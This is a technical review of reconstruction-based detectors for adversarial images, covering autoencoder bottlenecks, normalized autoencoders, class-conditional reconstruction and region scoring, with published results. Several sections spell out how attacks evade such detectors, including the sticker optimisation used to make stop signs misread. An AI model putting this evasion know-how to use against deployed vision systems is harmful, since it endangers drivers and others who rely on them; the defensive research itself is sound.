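Suppose training pictures have two pixels and come in two kinds, one with only the left pixel lit and the other with only the right. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both kinds exactly must also rebuild every combination of them. The picture (0.8, 0.6) has both pixels lit, so it belongs to neither kind, but its reconstruction error is zero.

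If the code has room for only one number, the autoencoder might keep just the left pixel. It then rebuilds the attacked picture (0.8, 0.6) as (0.8, 0) and the clean picture (0, 0.6) as (0, 0), both with a squared error of 0.36. The detector, which was certain to miss the attack with a larger code, can now catch it, but only by also flagging the clean picture.

A nonlinear network could do better by rebuilding only pictures of the two kinds. The error would then be 0.36 for (0.8, 0.6) and zero for every clean picture. Yamaç and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, such a network gives anomalies the highest possible errors for any network that rebuilds all the clean data exactly. Ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a network, because it doesn't penalise rebuilding the mixed picture well.

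Yamaç and colleagues repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and the other seven digits as anomalies. The AUC was 0.87 with a code of two numbers and 0.89 with nine, so the larger code helped slightly. In their experiment with degraded photographs, the ordinary autoencoder was too loose. It rebuilt clean photographs with a squared error of about 0.0000005, and strongly blurred ones almost equally well. Its average AUC over all 16 kinds and strengths of degradation was 0.50, which is chance level.

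The best code size for detecting an attacked image also depends on the perturbation. In the linear model of a 32 × 32 colour image, the model copies 2% of random noise with a code of 64 numbers and a third with a code of 1,024. The wider code still leaves two-thirds of the noise in the score, but it may reduce errors on clean images much more, so noise could become easier to detect. With the wider code, an attack that resembles the ordinary variation among training images would lose far more of its effect on the score than noise does.

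### Measuring the trade-off on brain scans

Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for β-VAEs, whose bottleneck tightens as the penalty weight β increases, in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They trained on 545 three-dimensional PET scans from 302 healthy people, which show how much glucose each area of the brain takes up. For testing, they took scans of 50 other healthy people and lowered the uptake in a pattern typical of Alzheimer's disease, at two levels of severity. These anomalies imitate a disease and were not designed to fool a classifier or avoid an alarm, so the results apply to attacks only by analogy.

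Ideally, the VAE would replace the affected tissue with healthy-looking tissue, leaving the whole anomaly in the difference between the scan and its copy. Senellart and colleagues therefore compared the copy of each altered scan with the healthy original. They divided this error by the error in the VAE's copy of the original, so a ratio of 1 means the anomaly did not make the copy any worse. They also measured how well the differences between the altered scans and their copies located the altered voxels (three-dimensional pixels), using average precision, which is 100% if every altered voxel shows a larger difference than every unaltered one.

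They trained 12 kinds of model, one for each combination of β (0.1, 1, 10 or 100) and code length (20, 64 or 256 numbers), with five random seeds each. Models with looser bottlenecks reconstructed healthy scans better but detected anomalies less well. The table gives results for codes of 64 numbers, along with two methods meant to reduce this trade-off.

| Model | Error on healthy scans (× 0.001) | Ratio, milder anomalies | Average precision, milder | Average precision, severe |
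|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 48% | 79% |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 51% | 81% |
| β = 30 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 53% | 80% |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 56% | 82% |
| β cycling up to 30 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 56% | 83% |
| β cycling up to 50 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 56% | 83% |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.31 | 56% | 85% |

An engineer with only healthy scans who picked the model with the lowest error would choose β = 1, which was the worst at detection. But the differences between neighbouring rows are small, and average precision for a single setting typically varied by one to five percentage points between runs.

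To study this variation, Senellart and colleagues trained the model with β = 10 and 64 latent numbers 30 times, changing only the random seed. The ratio varied widely and tended to be worse when the encoder placed the altered scans further from the healthy ones in latent space. In every run, these two groups were at least ten times as far apart as two groups of healthy scans. The decoder did not correct for this shift, so its reconstructions differed from the healthy originals.

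The first remedy varies β during training. In each of three cycles, β starts at 0, so that the VAE learns to reproduce detail, and then rises to 30 or 50 to bring the codes closer together. The other remedy, the Sparse VAE, changes the noise in the latent code. For an entry with mean μ, the variance is

σ² = α · μ²

where training sets α separately for each entry. The penalty favours a large α, so an entry stays precise only if it improves the copy enough to be worth the cost. The noise also trains the decoder to draw healthy brains from codes slightly outside the usual range. Over 30 seeds, average precision had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points for the Sparse VAE, against 3.3 for the ordinary model.

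Senellart and colleagues also compared 50 real Alzheimer's patients with 50 healthy people, giving each scan a single score. Every model had an AUC between 0.806 and 0.81, with no significant differences. This test is closer to attack detection, where the detector scores the whole image, and its results don't favor a tighter bottleneck. This may be because errors in healthy tissue make it harder to locate an anomaly but still raise the whole scan's score.

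### Training against low errors on outliers

Yoon and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, the normalized autoencoder, which turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp( −E(x) ) / Ω

The constant Ω makes the total probability equal 1. An image with a low error has a high probability, so the network can't give every image a low error without making the training images less probable. Training lowers the average error on real images and raises it on images sampled from p. Those samples tend to fall where the error is low, so if the network rebuilds some outlier well, sampling should eventually find it and training will raise its error. On MNIST, the normalized autoencoder was much less prone to rebuilding outliers than an ordinary one with the same architecture.

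*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) develops this method further for a particle physics experiment at CERN. The data are jets, or sprays of particles, each described by eight numbers. The physicists trained autoencoders on simulated jets from known processes and tested whether the error picked out hypothetical jets containing dark matter. With an ordinary autoencoder, the AUC rose early in training but then fell to about 0.5 as the error on known jets approached its minimum. Shrinking the code from six numbers to as few as two made no real difference, so a tighter bottleneck does not always fix the problem.

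The original normalized autoencoder was also hard to train because its training score could keep improving as the error on artificial samples rose without limit. A modified version avoided this, but after long training its region of low error spread beyond the known jets. The CMS version instead minimises the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the artificial samples. This distance is how far, on average, the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Detection was best when the distance was smallest, so the physicists could decide when to stop training without using examples of the jets they hoped to find.

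Training can take up to ten times as long as for the original normalized autoencoder, although the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Images would be harder to handle because, with n samples of d numbers each, the error in the estimated distance shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes about 2⁸, or 256, times as many samples when d is eight, and would take an impossible number for the 3,072 values in a small colour image. The collaboration suggests using an approximation for data with many dimensions.

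A normalized autoencoder could also raise more false alarms in an attack detector. It is trained to give a high error wherever training images are rare, including on unattacked signs in snow if the training set has few of them. The push-and-pull method of Yamaç and colleagues is more selective because it raises errors only for changes like those used in training, but for the same reason it may miss other kinds of attack.

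### Attacks designed around the detector

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether a small change to an image could make a VAE reconstruct a completely different one. On MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, changes of the size that fools classifiers had almost no effect on the reconstructions. Larger changes brought the reconstruction closer to the chosen target image, roughly in proportion to their size, and some of the altered images still resembled the originals. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders.

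This kind of attack would not hide an image from a reconstruction detector, because a reconstruction that shows something else has a large error. To pass unnoticed, an attacked image must fool the classifier while the autoencoder still reconstructs it accurately.

The detector MagNet failed against attacks that met a similar requirement. Meng and Chen reported high accuracy against attacks made without knowledge of MagNet. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed an attacker who knows how MagNet works but not the exact parameters of its autoencoders. Their attacks succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the perturbation (its L2 norm) rose only from 0.30 without MagNet to 0.45 with it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a length of 0.45 corresponds to a mean squared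 change of about 0.00007, roughly a fifteenth of the mean squared change from altering every value by 8/255.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner also bypassed ten detection methods other than MagNet. Several properties that these detectors relied on turned out not to be inherent in attacked images.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three detectors designed to find AI-generated images rather than attacked ones. These detectors use the autoencoder inside an image generator and treat a *low* reconstruction error as a sign that an image is AI-generated. Perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255 raised the errors of generated images enough to lower the AUC to 0.5 or below, and attacks computed on one autoencoder also worked against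 others.

This result suggests that an attacker could set off false alarms on images that the classifier reads correctly. An operator who responded by raising the threshold would miss more real attacks. The result is not direct evidence that attacks can be hidden, because the attacker here wanted to raise the reconstruction error, whereas someone avoiding a detector wants to lower it.

### What a strong detection claim implies

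Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean image x up to distance D if it labels x correctly and, for every image within D of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Rejecting x itself is a false alarm and counts as a failure, so the system can't become robust by rejecting everything.

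From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to distance D/2. Given a possibly attacked image x′, it works as follows:

1. If the system labels x′, use that label.
2. If the system rejects x′, search for an image within D/2 of x′ that it does not reject, and use the label of that image.

Suppose x′ lies within D/2 of a clean image x for which the system is robust. The search can always succeed, because x itself is within D/2 of x′ and the system does not reject it. Any image the search finds is within D/2 of x′ and therefore within D of x, so its label must be correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

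The search may take impossibly long for a neural network, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. But it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. If he is right, even a slow classifier would be a major breakthrough if it were far more robust than any known one. No one yet knows whether unlimited computing time would make such a classifier easier to build.

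The theorem gives a way to check published results. The share of images on which a system is robust is at least

1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean images)

provided the missed attacks include the worst possible ones. Suppose a VAE detector on CIFAR-10 has a false-positive rate of 5% and misses 5% of perturbations of up to 8/255, and the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. If those figures held for every possible attack of that size, they would imply a classifier that is at least 85% accurate against perturbations of 4/255. The best figure Tramèr could find in 2021, for training without extra data, was about 79%.

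Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. This was mainly because most of the 14 had been tested only on fixed attacks. Their detection rates may well be accurate for those attacks, but they are weak evidence of how well the detectors work against an attacker who adapts to them.

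The check needs a false-positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so an AUC alone isn't enough. It also doesn't cover stickers and patches, whose size is usually given as the number of neighbouring pixels they change. The proof relies on two steps of size D/2 never adding up to more than D, which this measure doesn't guarantee.

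## Checking the reconstruction against the classifier's prediction

Random noise and an attack can add similar amounts to the reconstruction error, but they usually affect the classifier differently. In *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021) changed the pixels of MNIST digits by up to 0.1. Random changes raised the classifier's error rate from 2.2% to 2.3%, while changes computed by an attack raised it to 82%. A detector that takes the predicted class into account might therefore flag the attack without flagging the noise.

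One check is to classify both the image and its reconstruction and measure how far the two predictions differ. Another is class-conditional reconstruction, in which the decoder rebuilds the image assuming the predicted class is correct. A poor reconstruction then suggests that the prediction is wrong.

### Comparing two predictions

Meng and Chen gave the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet a test of this kind because its pixel test was weak against attacks with a small reconstruction error. Let P be the classifier's probabilities for the image and Q its probabilities for the copy. The test measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

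JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + Q) and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

Suppose there are only two classes, and the classifier gives an image a 90% probability of being a stop sign. If it gives the copy 80%, the divergence is 0.01. If it gives the copy 10%, the divergence is 0.37. The largest possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Classifiers are often so confident that both probabilities are close to 1, and the divergence is then tiny even if the copy has made the classifier much less sure. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw class scores l by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities:

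Pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T)

If the top class's logit leads by 20 for the image and by 8 for the reconstruction, the divergence is about 0.0001 at temperature T = 1 and 0.028 at T = 10. MagNet runs the test at T = 10 and T = 40. The lower temperature worked better on attacks that left the classifier only slightly confident in its wrong answer, and the higher temperature worked better on attacks that made it very confident. Each threshold allowed false alarms on up to 1% of held-out clean images.

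The test misses the attack if the reconstruction keeps enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier, because the classifier then assigns both images the same wrong class. An autoencoder trained on pixel error may well produce such a reconstruction, since it is trained to reproduce its input.

### Training the autoencoder to preserve predictions

To avoid this, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, dropped the pixel error from training altogether. With M(x) now standing for the classifier's probabilities for an image x, and AE(x) for the copy, they trained an ordinary autoencoder on clean images to minimise

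KL( M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)) )

The detector uses the same quantity as its score. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system can replace the classifier's answer for the original image with its answer for the reconstructed copy.

This objective does not require the copy to look like the original, and on CIFAR-10 the copies look like noise at first glance. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that this is an advantage, because a perturbation computed for the neighbourhood of one image has no particular effect on a very different image. A perfect copy would also minimise the objective, but it would give every attacked image a score of zero. The narrow latent code (10 numbers for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10) makes perfect copying impractical.

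The new training objective mattered most for the stronger of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 0% after a Carlini–Wagner attack. Classifying the reconstructions instead of the attacked images brought its accuracy back to 80% with the new objective, but only to 17% with an autoencoder trained on pixel error. On MNIST, both kinds of autoencoder restored accuracy to about 99%.

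The table gives AUCs for the score. SLIDE is an attack that changes only the most influential pixel values at each step.

| Images | Carlini–Wagner, autoencoder unknown | SLIDE, autoencoder unknown | Carlini–Wagner, autoencoder known | SLIDE, autoencoder known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | above 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

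The last two columns are weaker evidence than they appear, because these attacks create the disagreement that the detector looks for. They were designed to make the classifier misclassify the copy, and it still classified at least 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images themselves correctly. To evade the detector, an attacker needs the classifier to give the same wrong answer for the image and the copy.

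Vacanti and Van Looveren found that attacks computed on one autoencoder often failed against a version of it saved earlier in training. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders and computed attacks on one of them. The classifier's accuracy was almost zero when MagNet used that autoencoder, but above 90% when it used another. Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret is not enough, however. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that worked against all of them, and these also worked against MagNet's autoencoders.

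The results for harmless changes are encouraging. Vacanti and Van Looveren scored CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, brightness changes and other corruptions. Images that the classifier misclassified because of the corruption scored on average 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as images whose predicted class stayed the same. These are averages, so they don't give the false-positive rate at any threshold.

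The method is part of Seldon's Alibi Detect library. An early version, described in Alibi Detect's *Variational Auto-Encoder Adversarial Detector*, used a VAE, but its default settings gave no weight to the reconstruction term or the penalty on the latent code, so it was variational only in drawing the code at random. *FACM* (2022) uses conditional versions of the autoencoder to correct the classifier's predictions, and reports that they train faster and more stably than the original.

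### Rebuilding an image as its predicted class

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A decoder conditioned on that label will reconstruct a speed limit sign and get much of the picture wrong, however faint the perturbation. Class-conditional reconstruction can therefore produce a large error for an attack that would barely increase the error of an ordinary VAE.

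This check helps by raising the scores of successful attacks, so that an engineer can set the threshold above the scores of noisy images. The error that noise adds remains, because a decoder that draws the correct sign still leaves out the noise.

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) built a detector of this kind from a capsule network, which groups neurons into capsules that each output a vector. The last layer has one capsule per class. The length of each capsule's vector indicates whether its class is present, and the direction describes properties such as the object's position and slant. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's vector, with the other classes' vectors set to zero. The detector raises an alarm if the distance between the image and its reconstruction is above the 95th percentile for held-out clean images.

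Frosst and colleagues also made two versions from ordinary convolutional networks. One divides the last hidden layer into a group of neurons for each class and rebuilds the image from the predicted class's group. The other uses the whole layer, regardless of the prediction. All three versions flagged perturbed images whether or not the predicted class had changed. An unchanged class therefore does not guarantee a low score, although the perturbations came from an attack method and random noise was not tested.

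In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the same three designs against more attacks. They measured the undetected rate, the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and raise no alarm. When a Carlini–Wagner attack targeted a chosen wrong class on MNIST, the undetected rate was 2% for the capsule network, 8% for the class-conditional convolutional network and 47% for the network that ignored the prediction. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the rate was at least 90% for all three. Qin and colleagues attribute the failure to pixel distance, which measures visual similarity less well for colour photographs.

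### When the attacker also targets the reconstruction

Both papers then tested attacks that try to keep the reconstruction error low. Qin and colleagues alternated steps that push the classifier towards a wrong class with steps that reduce the distance between the image and its copy. They let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small steps against the classifier alone. All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

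| Images | Network | PGD, fooled classifier | PGD, undetected | Reconstruction-aware, fooled classifier | Reconstruction-aware, undetected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Capsule | 86% | 0% | 51% | 34% |
| MNIST | Class-conditional | 95% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| MNIST | Ignores prediction | 100% | 0% | 96% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 55% | 10% | 54% | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Class-conditional | 89% | 28% | 90% | 84% |
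| Fashion-MNIST | Ignores prediction | 98% | 19% | 95% | 88% |
| House numbers | Capsule | 84% | 46% | 82% | 79% |
| House numbers | Class-conditional | 99% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| House numbers | Ignores prediction | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |

(For the class-conditional network on Fashion-MNIST, an appendix to the first version of the paper gives 78% and 72% instead of 90% and 84%.)

Detection worked poorly. The capsule network did best on every dataset, but on MNIST this was mostly because fewer attacks fooled its classifier. Of those that did, about two-thirds went undetected, nearly the same share as for the class-conditional network. Using the predicted class helped the convolutional networks only slightly here, and in one test, where the attacker accepted any wrong class on MNIST, it raised the undetected rate from 71% to 88%.

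An attack was more likely to fool the capsule network when the two classes looked alike. Qin and colleagues could often make it classify a shirt as a T-shirt, pullover, dress or coat, but an ankle boot only as a sandal or sneaker. Speed limit signs could also be difficult, because signs for 30 and 80 differ in only part of one digit.

Many of the undetected house numbers had come to look like the attacker's chosen digit. In a follow-up study, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) asked five people to label each image. For attacks computed on a substitute network, all five chose the attacker's digit for 70% of the successful, undetected images, compared with 14% for successful attacks on an ordinary network. Qin and colleagues argue that such images are no longer adversarial, because people and the classifier agree about them. This is reasonable for a blurry digit,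 but if a car's image of a road sign were altered this way, the car would still be wrong about the real sign. On CIFAR-10, attacked images did not reliably look like the target class.

The follow-up's detector combines three tests, raising an alarm if the pixel error is too large, if another class would give a better copy, or if the classifier assigns the copy to a different class. At a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, 29% of attacks designed to evade all three tests fooled the classifier undetected, compared with about 98% for two earlier detectors. But only 47% of the attacks fooled the new classifier at all, so about three in five of those went undetected.

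### Testing a conditional VAE on random noise

Kalaria and colleagues used a conditional VAE with a separate encoder and decoder for each class and a latent code of 128 numbers. They trained it on clean images with their true labels. At test time, they use the encoder and decoder for the class the classifier predicts, and the score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

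The detector converts this score into a conformal p-value. The printed formula counts the reference errors that are smaller than the score instead of those that are larger. This would give badly rebuilt images high p-values, although the text treats low p-values as suspicious. The reference errors come from the training images, which would probably make the alarm threshold too low, but the AUCs don't depend on that threshold.

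Kalaria and colleagues ran three rival methods themselves on MNIST. They used MagNet's pixel test without its reformer. Defense-GAN takes a generator trained on clean images and searches for the image it can produce that is closest to the input. PuVAE, which they describe as using a VAE, was designed to remove perturbations, so they used its reconstruction error as a score. In the table, FGSM attacks in a single step, R-FGSM adds a random step first, and DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between classes. "Total limit" means that the attack limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. An ideal detector would score 0.5 for random noise and 1 for every attack.

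| Change to the image | Conditional VAE | Defense-GAN | MagNet | PuVAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| FGSM, total limit | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| R-FGSM | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| R-FGSM, total limit | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
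| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The conditional VAE barely responded to noise and still detected every attack well. Defense-GAN responded just as little to noise but was much worse at detecting five of the seven attacks, so a low score for noise is useful only if the method still detects attacks well.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from using the predicted class. PuVAE, which scored 0.72, is also class-conditional rather than a plain VAE. *PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds an image once for every class and keeps the closest copy, without consulting the protected classifier. A digit 3 that the classifier labels an 8 can therefore still be rebuilt as a 3, which may explain PuVAE's weak results on some attacks. This doesn't explain the difference on noise, where the classifier's prediction was almost always correct and both methods should usually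 have chosen the same class. Differences in network design and training may account for some of that gap.

On CIFAR-10, the conditional VAE had an AUC of 0.51 for noise of up to 8/255, but an ordinary VAE would probably have done about as well. Such noise adds around 0.00033 to the squared error, which is 2% of the clean error of the ordinary VAE discussed earlier. If the standard deviation of clean scores is half their mean, that shift alone gives an AUC of 0.51.

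The results for attacks were much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For each attack, Kalaria and colleagues also report the lowest achievable sum of the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's 8.9% error rate on clean images. The last column shows this sum minus 8.9% and 5%, which is the smallest share of attacks the detector could miss at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images misread | AUC | Missed at 5% false positives |
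|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 40% | 0.91 | at least 24% |
| FGSM, total limit | 34% | 0.63 | at least 65% |
| R-FGSM | 41% | 0.91 | at least 25% |
| R-FGSM, total limit | 35% | 0.64 | at least 67% |
| PGD | 99% | 0.78 | at least 45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.86 | at least 33% |
| DeepFool | 94% | 0.75 | at least 47% |

None of these attackers knew about the detector. In a separate test, Kalaria and colleagues attacked the classifier and the conditional VAE together. Giving the VAE more weight made attacks harder to detect, but fewer of them succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the detector failed at high weights, where only a few attacks still fooled the classifier. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen class, but a determined attacker could try all nine wrong classes and keep the best result.

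### Clean images that the classifier gets wrong

Class-conditional reconstruction can cause a false alarm whenever the classifier misclassifies a clean image. If it labels an unaltered photograph of a cat as a dog, the decoder reconstructs it as a dog and the error rises, as it would after an attack. The capsule network of Qin and colleagues misclassified 0.6% of clean MNIST digits, and its detector flagged about two-thirds of those misclassified digits.

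These alarms limit the detector when the classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 8.9% of clean images, and their scores have the same distribution as those of attacked images. A threshold that catches 90% of attacks then also flags 90% of the misclassified clean images, for a false-positive rate of at least 8%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector could catch at most 56% of attacks, even if it never flagged a correctly classified clean image. The limit would be looser if the classifier's mistakes on clean images mostly involved similar classes, because the reconstructions would then be closer to the originals.

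Comparing predictions has the same side effect when the reconstruction restores the features of the correct class. Seldon's *Adversarial Auto-Encoder*, the documentation for Vacanti and Van Looveren's method, therefore suggests setting the threshold at about the 95th percentile even if every calibration image is clean.

The usefulness of such an alarm depends on who or what responds to it. A car that is about to treat a stop sign as a speed limit sign needs a warning whether the cause is an attacker, mud or an ordinary mistake, provided it can slow down or check a map. A security team looking for sabotage would waste time on alarms caused by ordinary mistakes. It might also want to know about failed attacks, which a detector that responds only to changed predictions tends to miss.

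An alarm caused by fog, for example, could help a driver. When Qin and colleagues tested the capsule network on digits with artificial fog, it misread 84% of them, and the detector flagged nearly all of the misread digits. The published rates don't include alarms on foggy digits that the network read correctly, and those alarms would not help the driver.

A poor reconstruction can also cause a false alarm when the classifier was right about the original image. In the follow-up by Qin and colleagues, a capsule network without special training assigned 33% of clean CIFAR-10 images to a different class after reconstruction. To make the test usable, Qin and colleagues had to train the network to classify the reconstruction and the original alike.

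Rare signs are especially likely to cause false alarms. If an autoencoder has seen very few 55 mph signs, its copy of one may look more like a common speed limit sign, and the predictions for the copy and the original will differ even though the classifier labeled the original correctly. Training a separate VAE for each class could make this worse. With the LISA dataset, the VAE for 55 mph signs would have two training images. A single network that takes the class as an extra input, as PuVAE does, can at least use the other classes to learn what signs have in common.

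## Stickers, patches and natural damage on real objects

Most of the attacks described so far changed an image file. A sticker on a real sign has to work at many distances and angles, so it is usually visible, but it covers only part of the scene. A detector that averages the reconstruction error over the whole picture can therefore miss it, even though a visible change should be easier to detect than a faint one.

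### How an attacker designs a sticker

Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single change δ that would work across many photographs of the same sign. They took photos at different distances, at different angles and in different light, added artificially cropped and brightened versions, and minimised

λ · ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over photos of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the change off the background. Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in photo i. J is small when the classifier f gives the attacker's chosen class y\*. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. To choose where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels. They then placed the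 stickers where the changes were concentrated.

Eykholt and colleagues photographed a real stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Stickers that looked like abstract art made a classifier trained on American signs label it "speed limit 45" in all 15 positions, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign. Stickers shaped like graffiti worked in 10 of the 15 positions. They cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the success rate of the art stickers averaged 70%.

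Camera noise does not necessarily weaken a patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten published patches into photographs. The attacks on ResNet-18, a common classifier, succeeded 46% of the time with patches alone and 77% to 78% of the time with both patches and random noise.

### How averaging hides a patch

If a patch covers a share a of the picture, the mean squared error is

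mean = a · (error on the patch) + (1 − a) · (error elsewhere)

Suppose a patch covers 5% of the picture and has a reconstruction error of 0.10, while the rest has an error of 0.01. The mean over the whole picture is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0145, which is below the threshold of 0.015 in Seldon's CIFAR-10 example. A clean picture of foliage or brickwork could easily score higher.

Distance makes this worse if the detector scores the whole camera frame. An object 40 feet away appears one-eighth as wide as it does at 5 feet, so it covers 1/64 of the area. A sticker that fills 5% of the frame at 5 feet fills 0.08% of it at 40 feet and adds about 0.00007 to the mean. Scoring the cropped sign avoids most of this loss, because the sticker's share of the crop stays about the same. But a distant sign occupies few pixels, so the enlarged crop is blurry, and autoencoders tend to rebuild blurry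 pictures well.

Alibi Detect's option of scoring only the pixels with the largest errors also helps. With this set to 5%, the patched picture in the example scores 0.10. However, a clean picture of railings might have errors just as large on 5% of its pixels, scattered along thin lines. The errors on a patch are next to one another, so a detector can use region-by-region scoring to tell the two pictures apart.

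### Scoring by region

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind, built to find patched pictures in training data. It is meant for attacks in which someone slips patched and mislabelled pictures into a training set so that the trained network associates the patch with a wrong class. AutoDetect uses an ordinary autoencoder, but region scoring needs only the error at each pixel, so it would also work with a VAE.

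The autoencoder rebuilds a 320 × 320 pixel picture. The program then averages the error within a 25 × 25 pixel window, which it moves across the picture one pixel at a time. Liezenga and colleagues call each window position a slice, and the picture's score is the highest average error of any slice. A patch the size of one slice covers only 0.6% of the picture. With the errors from the earlier example, the patch would raise the whole-picture mean from 0.01 to about 0.0105, but the slice that exactly covers it would have an average error of 0.10.

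Liezenga and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a bell curve to slice errors from clean pictures. The detector flags a new picture if its largest slice error exceeds a chosen percentile of that curve, and they recommend the 95th or higher.

The autoencoder was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It was tested on COCO, on a similar collection called VOC2007, and on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks assembled for the study. Each test compared the clean pictures with copies that had a colourful patch pasted at a random position, at 80% opacity. None of the patches were printed. The autoencoder's AUC was 0.97 on COCO and VOC2007 and 0.94 on the vehicles. PAD, a defence that looks for areas unlike their surroundings in content and texture, reached 0.63 on COCO, 0.73 on VOC2007 and 0.90 on the vehicles. Three methods from industrial inspection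 performed close to chance on COCO, perhaps because factory photographs vary much less than everyday ones.

### The size and number of regions

Liezenga and colleagues also varied the slice and patch sizes on COCO. The table gives some of the AUCs, with widths in pixels.

| Slice width | Patch of 10 | Patch of 15 | Patch of 25 | Patch of 40 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
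| 15 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

For each patch size, detection was best when the slice was the same size as the patch. A slice of 25 × 25 pixels rarely reveals a patch of 15 × 15, because the patch fills only 36% of the slice and averaging still hides it. Shrinking every slice doesn't solve this, because a small slice averages over so few pixels that a little noise or one sharp edge can give a clean picture a high score. Of the patch designs, a checkerboard was the easiest to detect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest.

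Taking the largest of many slice errors also raises the scores of clean pictures. About 144 slices of this size fit into a picture without overlapping. If each had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, more than 99.9% of clean pictures would raise an alarm. Liezenga and colleagues describe fitting their curve to all the slice errors, yet they report 95% accuracy on VOC2007 with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Half of those test pictures were clean, so the false-positive rate was at most 10%. Their program may instead fit the curve to each picture's largest slice error. An engineer can avoid the problem by calibrating on each picture's largest slice error, since the percentile rule and conformal p-values work for any score.

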